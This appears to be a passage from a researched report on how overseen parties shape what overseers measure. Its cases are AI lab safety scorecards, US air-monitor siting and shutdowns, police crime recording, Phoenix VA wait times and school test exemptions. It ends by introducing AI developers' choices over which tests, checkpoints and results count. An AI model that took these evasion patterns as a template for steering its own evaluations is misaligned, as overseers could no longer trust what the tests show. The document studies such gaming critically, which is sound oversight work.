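People who rate AI companies on safety have to decide how to score things a company has not disclosed. Buck Shlegeris (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes problems with two approaches in an essay on outside risk assessment. If raters use their best guess, a company that is doing worse than they expect benefits from keeping quiet. If they give bad scores for silence, readers can't treat the scores as the raters' best estimates, and a company can reply that the raters don't know what is going on. That reply is especially persuasive to the company's own employees and others who have seen private information.

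In the five-grade example, when half the companies are untested, the best guess for a silent company is 2.57. That guess is correct on average, but it lets 20 companies hide a 1 or a 2. If the overseer scores silence as a 1, no tested company gains by hiding its grade. The 50 companies that remain silent are then all untested, and they get a 1 although their true average is 3. The score becomes less accurate as the penalty works better, because companies with bad results stop being silent. The penalty also gives untested companies a reason to test, since they could expect a 3 on average.

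Shlegeris's example is AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies that Stein-Perlman ran until September 2025. It at first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about its security, and some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said this made the scorecard less credible or usable. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but replied that objective criteria based on public information could hardly capture it, and asked readers to suggest better criteria.

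AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies on how well they were preparing for extreme security threats. As of July 2025, Google DeepMind had the highest score, at only 5%, while Anthropic had 3% and the other five had zero. To meet the standard, a company had to prepare to protect its models even from top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations. A reader cannot tell from Google DeepMind's score how much of the shortfall is due to weak security and how much to secrecy.

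Adverse inference works poorly for security because two premises of unravelling don't hold. Describing defences in detail can help attackers, and outsiders would struggle to verify the description. A company with excellent security may therefore say as little as one with bad security. The premises hold much better for other questions, such as whether the safety tests covered the released version of a model. Answering that takes almost no effort and gives attackers very little, so an overseer has good reason to assume the worst of a developer that won't answer. Shlegeris suspects that many people will find it hard to accept assessments that assume the worst, but thinks they are plausibly worth attempting.

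An overseer can avoid the dispute by scoring disclosure itself. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open AI developers are, gives Google zero for disclosing what it pays for licensed data and zero for disclosing its main sources of new human-written data. Google had declined to publish either, citing safety and security for the second. Insiders can't dismiss these scores as mistaken, because the scores record only that Google did not disclose the information. But they don't give customers an estimate of how safe a product is.

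An overseer that can refuse something can penalize missing evidence through its decision without distorting its estimate. A government department could believe that a company's security is probably good and still decline to buy from it until the company shows evidence to someone the department trusts. A website that only publishes ratings has no purchase to withhold, so it can penalize the company only through its score.

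## Where and when to measure: the record of air pollution monitors

Some of the best evidence on coverage control comes from outdoor air monitoring in the United States, because satellites provide data for the places and days that ground monitors miss. Economists have found dirtier air just outside the monitors' reach and on days when the monitors were off. Most of these differences in pollution are small, and officials are responsible for only some of them.

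### How the American system works

The EPA sets limits for six common outdoor pollutants, and 140 state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether the air meets them, according to *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), a report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The main limit for fine particles (PM2.5) applies to the annual average over three years, and the EPA lowered it from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. Areas are in "attainment" if they meet the limits and "nonattainment" if they breach them.

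A county's official figure is the maximum among its monitors, as Acker, Holloway and colleagues explain in *Comparison of Policy-Relevant Air Quality Metrics Calculated With Sparse In Situ Monitoring* (2026). One monitor in a dirty spot can therefore put a whole county over the limit, and the same county may pass if it has no monitor there.

A state with a nonattainment area must write a plan to clean it up, and if the plan is inadequate, the federal government can withhold road funding. In 2017 the Alamo Area Council of Governments estimated that nonattainment could cost the San Antonio area in Texas up to $27.5 billion, or $36.2 billion if the EPA put the area in a more serious category. The council was not neutral, but its estimate shows how much local officials believed they stood to lose.

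Agencies use two kinds of PM2.5 monitor. The older kind draws air through a filter, which a technician collects and a laboratory weighs. Because each sample takes work, many of these sites sample only every third, sixth or twelfth day. The newer kind reports hourly without a technician and now costs less to run, about $22,000 a year compared with $41,000. The share of sites that sample intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% (193 of 956 sites) in 2023.

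Mu and colleagues explain that an agency gains little by missing more than the permitted 25% of its samples. An area with too little data becomes "unclassifiable", which in practice the EPA treats like attainment, but the EPA can still declare a PM2.5 violation on as few as 11 days of data in a quarter if those readings are too high. An agency that wanted to pass would do better to lose the data from only a few of its most polluted days.

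### Where the monitors are

States have plenty of leeway over where to place their monitors. Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act’s Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* describes work in which the economists Grainger, Schreiber and Chang compared the chosen sites with satellite measurements. Some monitors appeared to be in places cleaner than the rest of the county, such as upwind of a major pollution source. Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022) reports that Grainger and another economist, Alan Krupnick, have both found evidence of monitors that may sit just outside hotspots.

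A monitor in a clean location does not prove that anyone was avoiding a dirty one. Agencies usually put monitors where many people live, and a site also needs electricity and a willing landlord. As the article in Resources acknowledges, statistics can show that monitors miss hotspots but cannot show why. According to *Corbett A. Grainger*, a profile of the economist by the research network CESifo, Grainger and Schreiber found that local regulators tend to choose relatively clean areas when federal oversight is limited. That pattern is harder to explain innocently, because sites would need electricity and a landlord under close oversight too.

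Grainger and Schreiber (2019), in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?*, examined whether income and race also affected where monitors were placed. They divided the map into grid cells and used satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide and census data on residents to estimate the probability that a cell contains a monitor. Regulators tended to avoid pollution hotspots, but less so in high-income and predominantly white areas. A polluted poor neighbourhood would then be less likely to get a monitor than an equally polluted rich one.

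Other comparisons also found uneven monitoring, though they don't show that anyone chose it. In Tampa, Florida, Black, Hispanic and poor residents tended to live closer to pollution sources and further from monitors than the county's population as a whole. Nationally, areas with more people of colour have fewer monitors even after accounting for population density, according to Public Health Post's *Under-Monitored, Over-Exposed*. The difference was largest where more American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders live.

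Siting studies that use satellite data depend on the satellites measuring differences between places accurately. The economist Meredith Fowlie told Undark that the EPA's monitors measure pollution directly, while satellite estimates are "informed guesses coming out of a very challenging prediction exercise". Fowlie has used such estimates herself, in *Bringing Satellite-Based Air Quality Estimates Down to Earth* (Fowlie, Rubin and Walker 2019), to assess how far the monitors over- or understate people's exposure. A satellite measures through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so it can pick up smoke too high for anyone to breathe. If it consistently overestimates pollution in one spot, that spot will look like an unmonitored hotspot. This problem affects studies of timing less, because they compare different days at the same place, so a constant error cancels out.

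Polluters can also take advantage of the wind by emitting more when it blows their emissions away from a monitor. Sun (2025), in *Go with the Wind*, compared the daily emissions of American coal-fired power plants from 2011 to 2022 with the wind direction at each plant. Instruments in the plants' chimneys measured the emissions, which avoids the errors of satellite estimates. Sun scored each day from −1, when the wind blew straight from the plant to the nearest monitor in a national network, to 1, when it blew straight from the monitor to the plant. Each one-point rise in the score was associated with about 245 more pounds of sulphur dioxide a day, about 1% of the average. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with 0.8% more sulphur dioxide and 0.4% more nitrogen oxides.

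On days with a favourable wind, the plants did not burn significantly more fuel or generate significantly more electricity, but they released more sulphur dioxide per unit of fuel. This suggests that they had partly turned off their scrubbers, the equipment that cleans exhaust gases. Scrubbers cost an estimated $84 to $265 to run for each ton of sulphur dioxide removed. Power plants that burn natural gas, a cleaner fuel, did not respond to the wind.

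The one-point rise corresponded to 307 pounds when the nearest monitor was in the plant's own state, and to 52 pounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it was across a state border. One would expect this if plants worry mainly about their own state's regulator. But the difference between the two figures is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

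### The one-day-in-six schedule

The published one-day-in-six schedule made it unusually easy for Zou to isolate the effect of monitoring. Hardly anything in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle. Monitoring days also rotate through the week, so weekends cannot distort the comparison. If the air was regularly cleaner on monitoring days, the monitoring was the likely reason.

Zou used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 for areas around 1,193 monitoring sites. The satellite passes at about 10:30 a.m. and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air scatter or absorb, averaged over squares 10 kilometres wide. Pollution was about the same on each of the five unmonitored days and 1.6% lower on average on the monitored day, a gap similar to the one between weekdays and weekends.

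No gap appeared around sites that sampled every day. There was also none around more than 800 sites that mostly follow the same calendar but measure toxic pollutants that have no outdoor limit. Agencies closed 490 of the one-in-six sites during the period. The gap around those sites was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, although the calendar still showed which days would have been monitored.

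The closures also show how the gap arose. Zou compared the closed sites with sites in the same state that stayed open. After the closures, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and barely changed on the rest. Polluters had apparently been cutting back for a day at a time, so the pollution on unmonitored days was the normal level. If they had instead been moving their dirtiest work to unmonitored days, those days should have become cleaner once the monitor was gone.

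The gap was largest, at more than 7%, when a county's PM2.5 in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms, the annual limit at the time. There was no detectable gap when the air had been far below the limit. Suppose a site that samples every sixth day records an average of 8.8 micrograms and the air is 7% dirtier on the other five days. The true average is then (8.8 + 5 × 9.4) / 6, or about 9.3, so an area above today's limit of 9 would pass. With a gap of 1.6%, the true average would be 8.9 and the area would rightly pass. A year-round gap of 7% is an extreme case, since Zou found gaps that large only after months of high pollution. A change in satellite readings also need not mean an equal change at ground level.

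More frequent sampling seemed to narrow the gap. Around sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically insignificant, though Zou detected a response at those far from any daily monitor.

Large gaps were more common in counties where much of the workforce makes wood products. Wood plants pollute heavily, and because they run at only about 60% of capacity, they can move work to another day more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock. Cities also issued extra pollution warnings on monitored days, but these probably explain only a small part of the gap, since Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Those warnings still suggest that some officials took the schedule into account.

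### Monitors that go off before bad days

Polluters have no off-days to exploit when a monitor runs daily, but the agency that runs it can still switch it off. Fisman and colleagues describe how China transferred control of its stations from local governments to outside contractors. American states still run their own stations. Mu and colleagues looked for monitors that stopped recording when their operators expected dirty air.

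They could not observe what officials expected, so they used the public pollution alerts that agencies issue based on their forecasts. Their first case was the Jersey City firehouse monitor that was out of action during the 2013 traffic jam. The city had 21 separate alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. That rate fell by about 10 percentage points in the week centred on the start of an alert, and by about 29 points, or a third, on the alert day and the day before it.

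Twenty-one episodes is a small sample for a standard statistical test, so the economists used *randomisation inference*. They assigned the monitor 21 random fictitious alert dates, calculated the change in its recording rate around those dates, and repeated this 5,000 times. If alerts were unrelated to the gaps, the change around the real dates should have been typical of the random sets. But only 1.4% of the random sets produced a change as large as the real one in either direction. This result concerns the monitor's record over seven years and cannot establish what happened during the traffic jam.

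The economists then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015 and covering all the regulated pollutants except lead. At the usual 5% threshold, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by luck alone. The test flagged 11.7%, or about 159, and the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Something other than luck was affecting dozens of monitors, although luck could still account for two in five of those flagged. The economists call the flagged monitors "interesting" and do not accuse any particular agency.

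The flagged monitors were also clustered, with 60% of them in fourteen metropolitan areas. In and around Phoenix, Arizona, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, where chance would have produced about four. Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. Since the test did not use location, the clusters suggest that the cause lies with particular state or local agencies. Monitors in nonattainment counties were 64% more likely to be flagged than others in the same state.

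The working paper dates from 2021, and the study appeared in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in May 2026. In the revised abstract, Mu and colleagues still report a reduction of a third in Jersey City and clusters in 14 metropolitan areas, and they add satellites to the methods they assess for deterring such shutdowns.

The 2021 version put the cost to health at $67.4 million a year for each flagged PM2.5 monitor. The calculation takes several steps:

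- The monitor misses an estimated 0.8 days a year on which pollution exceeds the daily limit of 35 micrograms.
- Each such day, if recorded, goes with a 9.6-point higher chance that the EPA will put the county in nonattainment within three years.
- Nonattainment lowers a county's PM2.5 by an average of 1.6 micrograms.
- A fall of 10 micrograms lowers adult death rates by 6%.

In an average county of 1.55 million people, that comes to about 7.6 avoidable deaths a year. The economists valued each death at $8.9 million, a figure the EPA commonly uses. The second step is the weakest because it is a correlation. Counties that record more very bad days also tend to have dirtier air overall, and one more reading might not change their status. The estimate of missed days is itself a projection from nearby monitors. The $67.4 million suggests that a few missing days could matter a good deal, but it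 is not a measured loss.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

In September 2025 the EPA Office of Inspector General published its own analysis of whether monitoring was missing pollution. It compared days when monitors were online with days when they were off, using a dataset that estimates daily PM2.5 for every square kilometre of the 48 contiguous states from satellite images, weather and ground readings. For 2014 to 2020, estimated pollution on off days was about 4% higher (0.28 micrograms per cubic metre) at sites scheduled to sample every day, and about 9% higher (0.60 micrograms) at sites scheduled to sample every third day. The result for sites scheduled to sample every sixth day was inconclusive.

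These averages do not fit well with Zou's results, which showed a clear gap at one-in-six sites and almost none at one-in-three sites. The two analyses cover different periods and use different methods. The Inspector General's calculation used a single explanatory factor, whether the monitor was on, and did not adjust for season, weather or differences between sites. If monitors in dirtier places were off more often, that alone would create a gap. The inspectors also included days affected by wildfires, which the EPA excludes when it judges compliance. The dataset draws partly on ground readings, so its estimates could change simply because the nearest monitor was off. The Inspector General acknowledged that weaknesses in the model may have made the estimates less accurate.

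The inspectors also compared each of 877 sites with itself, which removes the differences between sites. Because they ran more than a thousand tests, they used a strict threshold to limit false alarms.

| Type of site | Sites tested | Dirtier when off | Dirtier when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 (35.7%) | 17 |
| Daily | 609 | 22 (3.6%) | 24 |

(Some sites changed type during the period and appear in both rows.) The differences at intermittent sites are mostly in one direction and hard to attribute to chance. Daily sites were about as likely to differ in one direction as in the other, so this test provides little evidence that agencies generally switch off their monitors on bad days. With a more lenient threshold, 71 daily sites were dirtier when the monitor was off and 43 when it was on. That leans towards missed pollution, but because 43 sites showed the opposite, something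 else must also make online and offline days differ, and the inspectors suggest wildfires.

At 173 sites, the air was dirtier when the monitors were off. Accounting for this gap moved 31 of those sites, or 18%, from below the current limit of 9 micrograms to above it. These 31 are only about 3.5% of the sites tested, but each could be in an area that has wrongly escaped a clean-up plan.

The EPA told the inspectors that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. An internal EPA study from 2022 had found that the network as a whole was no more likely to miss data when pollution was high, but that 79 of 1,343 PM2.5 sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites were.

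### What else could explain the gaps

Chance is the easiest explanation to exclude. It would not produce a dip in pollution that recurs every sixth day for 13 years and disappears when a monitor closes, or lead to 23 monitors being flagged around Phoenix. Chance is still a good explanation for any single flagged monitor if there is no other evidence against that monitor.

Satellite error cannot explain the shutdowns that Mu and colleagues found, because their test used only alerts and the monitors' own records. It also doesn't explain the behaviour of the power plants. It could explain Zou's result only if the errors followed a six-day cycle and occurred only near sites with a limit to meet. But satellite error is a serious concern for the siting studies and for the Inspector General's national averages.

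Bad weather might both raise pollution and disable monitors. Mu and colleagues trained three types of statistical model to predict which readings would be missing from temperature, rain, wind and other conditions. None did better than guessing that every reading would be present, so weather is an unlikely cause of the gaps.

Maintenance before an expected pollution episode is harder to rule out. The flagged monitors' recording rates began to fall some days before the alert, which could happen if technicians were servicing them in preparation or if officials were avoiding measuring the build-up of dirty air that usually precedes an alert. The higher rate of flagged monitors in nonattainment counties fits avoidance somewhat better, but agencies in dirty areas might also prepare more carefully. The statistics link the gaps to the forecasts but don't establish what the officials intended.

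Maintenance logs could help. An agency that misses a scheduled reading should submit a code explaining why, and the federal system has 143 codes for this and similar purposes. Agencies decide how to interpret the codes, and the EPA rarely checks. For a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimated that the agency would submit about 446,000 data points for PM2.5 alone over the three years such an audit covers, including nearly 3,000 codes for missing readings. The inspectors found no improper use of the codes and did not claim to have shown misconduct at any site, though their evidence was mainly statistical.

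### Officials or polluters

The gaps have different causes, and Morehouse and Rubin point out in *Downwind and Out* (2021) that each kind of strategic behaviour needs a different remedy.

| Gap | Who creates it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor in the hotspot | The agency that places monitors | Where the air is dirty |
| A daily monitor is off on bad days | The agency that runs it | The pollution forecast |
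| Cleaner air on scheduled days | Polluters, sometimes with local officials' help | The schedule |
| More emissions when the wind is favourable | Polluters | The wind and the monitor's location |

Only the first two are coverage control; in the others, polluters change their conduct. The type of site helps to distinguish these cases. Intermittent sites measure on fixed dates that polluters can plan around, so a gap between scheduled and unscheduled days suggests that polluters changed their conduct. Daily sites leave polluters no schedule to plan around, so a gap is more likely to come from the agency or its equipment. The Inspector General's site-by-site results are therefore mainly evidence about polluters, and the case against agencies rests largely on the siting research and the study by Mu and colleagues.

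Industry representatives told the EPA that it would not be economical for factories to track the monitors or alter production to suit them. That may be true of many factories, but Sun's power plants seem to have adapted to the monitors without altering production, by cleaning their exhaust less. Officials can also respond to where the monitors are. In China, the central government mostly chooses the sites. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that local governments there targeted their clean-up near automated monitors, which lowered pollution near the monitors by 3.2% compared with areas further away.

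A polluter that can see live readings doesn't need to know the sampling schedule to evade a monitor either. In 2017 the Texas environmental agency gave a company air data at five-minute intervals, in nearly real time. Texas considers the data public, although receiving them requires a server. According to a national news organisation, the company allegedly used the data to change its pattern of emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. Oklahoma gave one of the same company's plants similar access, then revoked it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep readings below the limits. Daily sampling would not prevent this kind of evasion, since the monitoring was already continuous.

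The first of the EPA Office of Inspector General's two recommendations was to stop publishing the calendar for intermittent sites and give it only to the agencies and laboratories that need it. The EPA agreed to this during the evaluation, and the inspectors recorded the change as complete in December 2024. The change may not achieve much, because local officials still get the dates, and Zou's work suggests that some of them help to coordinate the cutbacks. The cycle is also regular, so anyone who knows one past sampling date can work out the next by counting forward six days.

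The second recommendation was to screen the network regularly against satellites or other independent measurements, and to follow up on sites that seem to miss pollution. The EPA promised an internal screening tool for PM2.5 by 30 January 2026 and said it would extend the tool to other pollutants as needed. Such a tool could flag gaps of either kind, whoever caused them. It would be less useful for judging where monitors are placed, because comparing days when a monitor is on with days when it is off cannot reveal a hotspot that the monitor never covers.

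## What gets counted: police, hospital and school statistics

A burglary enters the crime statistics only if a police officer records it. Unlike switching off an air monitor, leaving out a burglary creates no gap that an overseer can see. Hospitals and schools have similarly chosen which patients and pupils to count. In all three fields, investigators or researchers have found omissions that made performance look better than it was.

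### Police: when a report becomes a crime

In England and Wales, 43 local police forces receive most crime reports and decide whether each one counts as a crime. National rules set out when officers must record a crime, but the officers apply the rules themselves. A case may be left out of the statistics because the police never record it, or because they record it and later cancel it, which they call "no-criming". They are supposed to cancel a crime only if new information shows that none took place.

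Parliament took up the problem after James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, raised concerns about the crime figures. His member of parliament, Bernard Jenkin, chaired the House of Commons committee on public administration. The committee acknowledged that Patrick's decision to come forward was "instrumental in prompting this inquiry", according to the legal magazine The Justice Gap. In April 2014 the committee reported strong evidence that the police under-recorded crime, particularly rape and other sexual crimes, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). The same year, the statistics regulator removed the figures' National Statistics status, a mark of quality, because the underlying data might not be reliable.

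Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects the police, then checked whether the 43 forces had recorded a sample of 6,880 reported crimes. Its report, *Crime Recording* (2014), estimated that forces failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors had looked where they expected to find crimes, so they could have missed other unrecorded crimes among incidents that the police had filed as anti-social behaviour.

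Of the crimes that were recorded, 96% were in the right category, so an auditor who checked only those would have found few errors.

The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cancellations and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 rapes. Cancellation removed far fewer crimes than failure to record did, since the police cancelled only 3.1% of recorded crimes overall. But they cancelled 7.3% of recorded rapes, and a fifth of the rape cancellations the inspectors checked were wrong.

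It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Officers made many allegations in an online survey, but none came forward with firm evidence, and the inspectors found little proof of dishonest manipulation. Several forces accepted that pressure to perform had distorted recording in the past. The inspectors blamed most of the failures on weak leadership and supervision and on poor knowledge of the rules. The remedy depends on the cause, because training won't help staff who know the rules but feel pressure to ignore them.

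The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a household survey, provides a second source that covers people's experience of crime, including crimes they never reported. Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?* reports that in 2014 the survey's estimate of sexual offences was ten times the number in police records. Most of the missing offences had probably never been reported to the police. If forces had recorded every sexual offence reported to them, their total would have risen by about a third, and the survey's estimate would still have been more than seven times that total. The survey can therefore show that police figures miss a great deal of crime, but an audit was needed to show how much of it had been reported to the police and not recorded.

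The survey also has gaps, since it omits crimes against businesses and cannot interview murder victims. In 2024 it too lacked accreditation, the current name for National Statistics status, because of poor response rates. By July 2026, when the Office for National Statistics published its bulletin *Crime in England and Wales*, the survey had regained accreditation but the police figures had not.

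Police recording of crime in England and Wales has improved considerably since 2014. The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimated that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 92.4% in 2021–22, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). A report the inspectorate published in August 2025 put the share at 94.8%, according to Police Professional's *Improvements in how forces are recording crime, but too many left unrecorded*. The inspectorate explains that its first audit measured the police as a whole, while later ones measured each force separately. This change in method is unlikely to account for so large a rise, and the nine forces that the regulator interviewed all said that inspections had been instrumental in improving their recording.

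The Independent reported that forces recorded 93.6% of violent crimes but only 51.9% of crimes involving anti-social behaviour aimed at a particular person or group, which is far below the average. The Home Office, the ministry that collects the data, cannot tell from a force's figures whether the force has recorded the right crimes, so for most forces nobody knows how accurate the current figures are until inspectors return.

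A police force that records more of the crimes reported to it will seem to have more crime. Police recorded 4.2 million crimes in 2014/15 and 6.6 million in the year to June 2025, and the Office for National Statistics said better recording had largely influenced the rise, according to LBC. But if people had reported the same crimes throughout, raising the share recorded from 80.5% to 94.8% would have brought the total to only about 4.9 million. The rest of the rise must have other causes, such as changes in the counting rules, more reporting by victims or more crime.

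### Hospitals: when the clock starts

In 2013 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) expected its hospitals to see patients within 14 days. For new patients in Phoenix, Arizona, the measured wait began when staff booked an appointment or added the patient to an official electronic waiting list. A veteran could ask for an appointment and wait months before either happened, and none of that time would count.

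*Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), an interim report by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, compared recorded waits with real ones for a random sample of 226 new patients' primary care appointments from the 2013 financial year. Official data showed an average wait of 24 days, with 43% of patients waiting more than 14 days. Inspectors found an average of 115 days, with 84% waiting more than 14. At least a quarter of the patients had received some other care at the hospital or its clinics, such as emergency treatment. But the sample included only people who had eventually been seen, so it left out those still without an appointment.

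The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), identified more than 3,500 veterans who were waiting but were not on the official list, which had about 1,400 names. About 1,800 of them had asked for an appointment when they enrolled, but the department responsible for scheduling did not use the computer-generated report that listed them. Others had phoned a helpline, whose staff printed out their details for another office. Some staff kept printouts in their desks for weeks, then destroyed them after booking the appointments because they contained personal information. As a result, inspectors could not work out how long those patients had waited.

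Holding back a new patient's request required no false entry, but staff in Phoenix also entered false dates for existing patients, which is tampering. The wait for existing patients was supposed to run from the date the patient wanted to be seen. Thirty of the 40 schedulers and supervisors whom inspectors asked said they based that date on when an appointment was available, which produced a recorded wait of zero days.

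In February 2014, the chief of primary care explained in an email how better service could make the figures worse. The share of new patients seen within 14 days of booking had dropped from 50% to 35%, which the chief attributed to clerks taking people off the waiting list more efficiently. When clerks filled only the nearest slots, the few patients they booked had short recorded waits and everyone else stayed on the list. Filling later slots gave more people an appointment but lowered the percentage.

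The hospital's director had claimed the 50% figure in a self-assessment for 2013, but inspectors put the true share at about 13%. The self-assessment led to a performance rating that earned the director a 1.5% pay rise and a bonus of $8,495, both of which the VA later withdrew.

English emergency departments had a four-hour waiting-time target in the early 2000s. Performance against it counted towards a hospital's published star rating, and managers of badly rated hospitals were more likely to lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes hospitals that made patients wait in ambulances queued outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The recorded waiting time could then be accurate but exclude the wait outside, during which the ambulances were unavailable for other emergencies.

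In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. The queues outside may not explain the whole difference. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the period when performance was measured, which changed how they behaved under observation but not what the figures covered. Bevan and Hood could not establish how common these tactics were, because nobody systematically audited the data.

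Some of the improvement was probably real. The official share of patients staying more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, also found evidence that patients were more satisfied when they spent less time in the departments.

Ambulance services could influence their results through how they classified calls. Their target was to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the share of emergency calls put in that category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50% across services. A service that puts fewer calls in the category has fewer to reach within eight minutes, but patients may suffer if it leaves out urgent cases.

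### Schools: who counts in the results

Schools can raise their pass rate by exempting pupils who are likely to fail. Suppose a school needs a pass rate of 60% on a test that 58 of its 100 pupils would pass. If it classifies five of the others as having a disability that exempts them, its pass rate rises to 61% (58 of 95), even though it has taught its pupils nothing more.

*Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) examined whether Florida schools classified more pupils as disabled after the state introduced a test that affected schools' ratings. Many pupils in special education did not count towards those ratings. The study used individual pupils' records from several large counties to compare classifications before and after the test began. Schools became significantly more likely to classify poor pupils and pupils with low past scores as disabled, and the change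 was concentrated in low-income schools at risk of failing the state's standards.

The test might also have helped teachers spot real learning difficulties, which would be a good reason to classify more pupils. This doesn't explain as well why the increase was concentrated in schools at risk of failing, though those schools might have had more pupils with undiagnosed difficulties.

In Texas in the 1990s, a school's rating depended on the pass rates of several groups, such as Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils, as well as the rate for the whole school. A school gained more by exempting a weak pupil in the group that was holding down its rating from testing than by exempting an equally weak pupil in another group. *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) tested whether exemption rates followed these incentives. It compared changes in the rates across groups within the same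 school, across schools, and across periods with different rules.

They found a moderate amount of strategic behaviour. Because they compared groups within a school, a general change such as a larger special education budget could not easily explain the finding. An effect of this size would not account for a large statewide improvement in results, but it could matter to a school just below a threshold, like the one in the example.

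### What the cases have in common

Each organisation applied the rule for who or what counted in the data used to judge it, and stood to gain by leaving certain cases out.

| Record | Who applied the rule | What a good figure brought | What the figure left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crime | Police officers and staff | Success against performance targets | Reports that the police never recorded |
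| Waits in Phoenix | Hospital schedulers | Better ratings, pay and bonuses | Time before a booking or listing |
| Waits in English emergency departments | Hospital staff | A better star rating and safer jobs for managers | Time in an ambulance outside |
| School test results | School staff who classified pupils | A better school rating | Pupils newly exempt from the results |

A fixed threshold made small omissions valuable to hospitals and schools near the line. The police are a looser fit, since forces faced general pressure to show falling crime as well as specific targets. (Employers who decide for themselves whether a law on auditing AI hiring tools applies to them are also drawing the boundary of their own oversight.)

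Nobody routinely counted the excluded cases. An air regulator can count the days a monitor missed, but before the 2014 audit the Home Office had no reliable figure for the share of reported crimes missing from police records. It therefore could not calculate worst-case bounds even for reported crimes. Pupils exempt from school results were easier to count because they still appeared in enrolment records, but that count does not show how many would have been exempt without the pressure of a rating.

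### When local discretion is right

Some cases should be left out of the count, and the people handling them may be best placed to say which. The police were right about roughly four-fifths of the cancellations that HMIC reviewed. In Phoenix, one of the whistleblowers gave inspectors 69 enrolment applications that the hospital had not processed, but 36 of the applicants had indicated that they did not want care. Counting all 69 as patients waiting for an appointment would have exaggerated the delay. In schools, an ordinary test is a poor measure of what some children with disabilities have learned.

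Strict counting has also caused errors in police records. Some forces told the Office for Statistics Regulation that fear of failing an inspection encouraged officers to record doubtful cases, and the inspectorate estimated that several forces were over-recording in some way. Officials responsible for recording standards could also be reluctant to cancel recorded crimes. A 2017 change to the national rules required police to record two crimes in certain cases involving harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour. Police forces welcomed the rule's reversal in 2023, but some people worried that the reversal would make patterns of domestic abuse harder to see.

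More rules will not remove judgment from crime recording, because an officer still has to decide whether an account of a fight describes an assault. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics* points to at least fifty years of research showing that recorded crime depends on how the police define their own work.

The stronger case is for letting staff use their judgment and having someone else check a sample of what they exclude. HMIC did this with police reports, but inspectors in Phoenix could not check the printouts that staff had destroyed. To avoid encouraging over-recording, an audit would also need to count crimes that the police should not have recorded.

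### How the omissions came to light

Whistleblowers brought two of the cases to public attention. James Patrick prompted the parliamentary inquiry into police figures, and two doctors, Samuel Foote and Katherine Mitchell, were the principal complainants about Phoenix. In English emergency departments, a second source, the patient survey, revealed the discrepancy, while health inspectors documented the ambulance queues. In the school studies, economists found the patterns in data on the pupils themselves, without a whistleblower or a second source.

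Whistleblowers can explain how staff leave cases out, which a survey usually cannot reveal, but they may not know how many cases are missing or what the consequences were. One alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments in Phoenix. The watchdog did find 40 patients who had died while on the official waiting list, and it reviewed the records of 3,409 patients in all. It found 28 clinically significant delays in care, six of them involving patients who had died, but could not conclusively say that delays had caused any deaths.

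The Phoenix case also shows how long an organisation can resist evidence from its own auditors. The watchdog had published 18 reports on scheduling problems in the veterans' health system since 2005. In a 2007 audit, it reviewed 300 referrals and found more than 180 veterans missing from waiting lists they should have been on. Health officials attributed the unexplained differences in waiting times to patients' preferences, then acknowledged that their system lacked the documentation to support this.

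## What AI developers decide when their models are tested

Florida's schools could influence which pupils counted towards their ratings, but the state set the test. An AI developer usually chooses both the test and the version of the model being tested. Before a release it makes at least seven coverage decisions: which hazards to test for, which benchmarks and thresholds to use, which checkpoint to test, whether to leave safeguards on, how hard to try to draw out the model's full ability, how long outsiders get to test it, and which results go into the system card.

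### From the choice of hazards to the test itself

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared how eight AI companies, including OpenAI, had let outsiders test their models in 2025. Much of its information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey.

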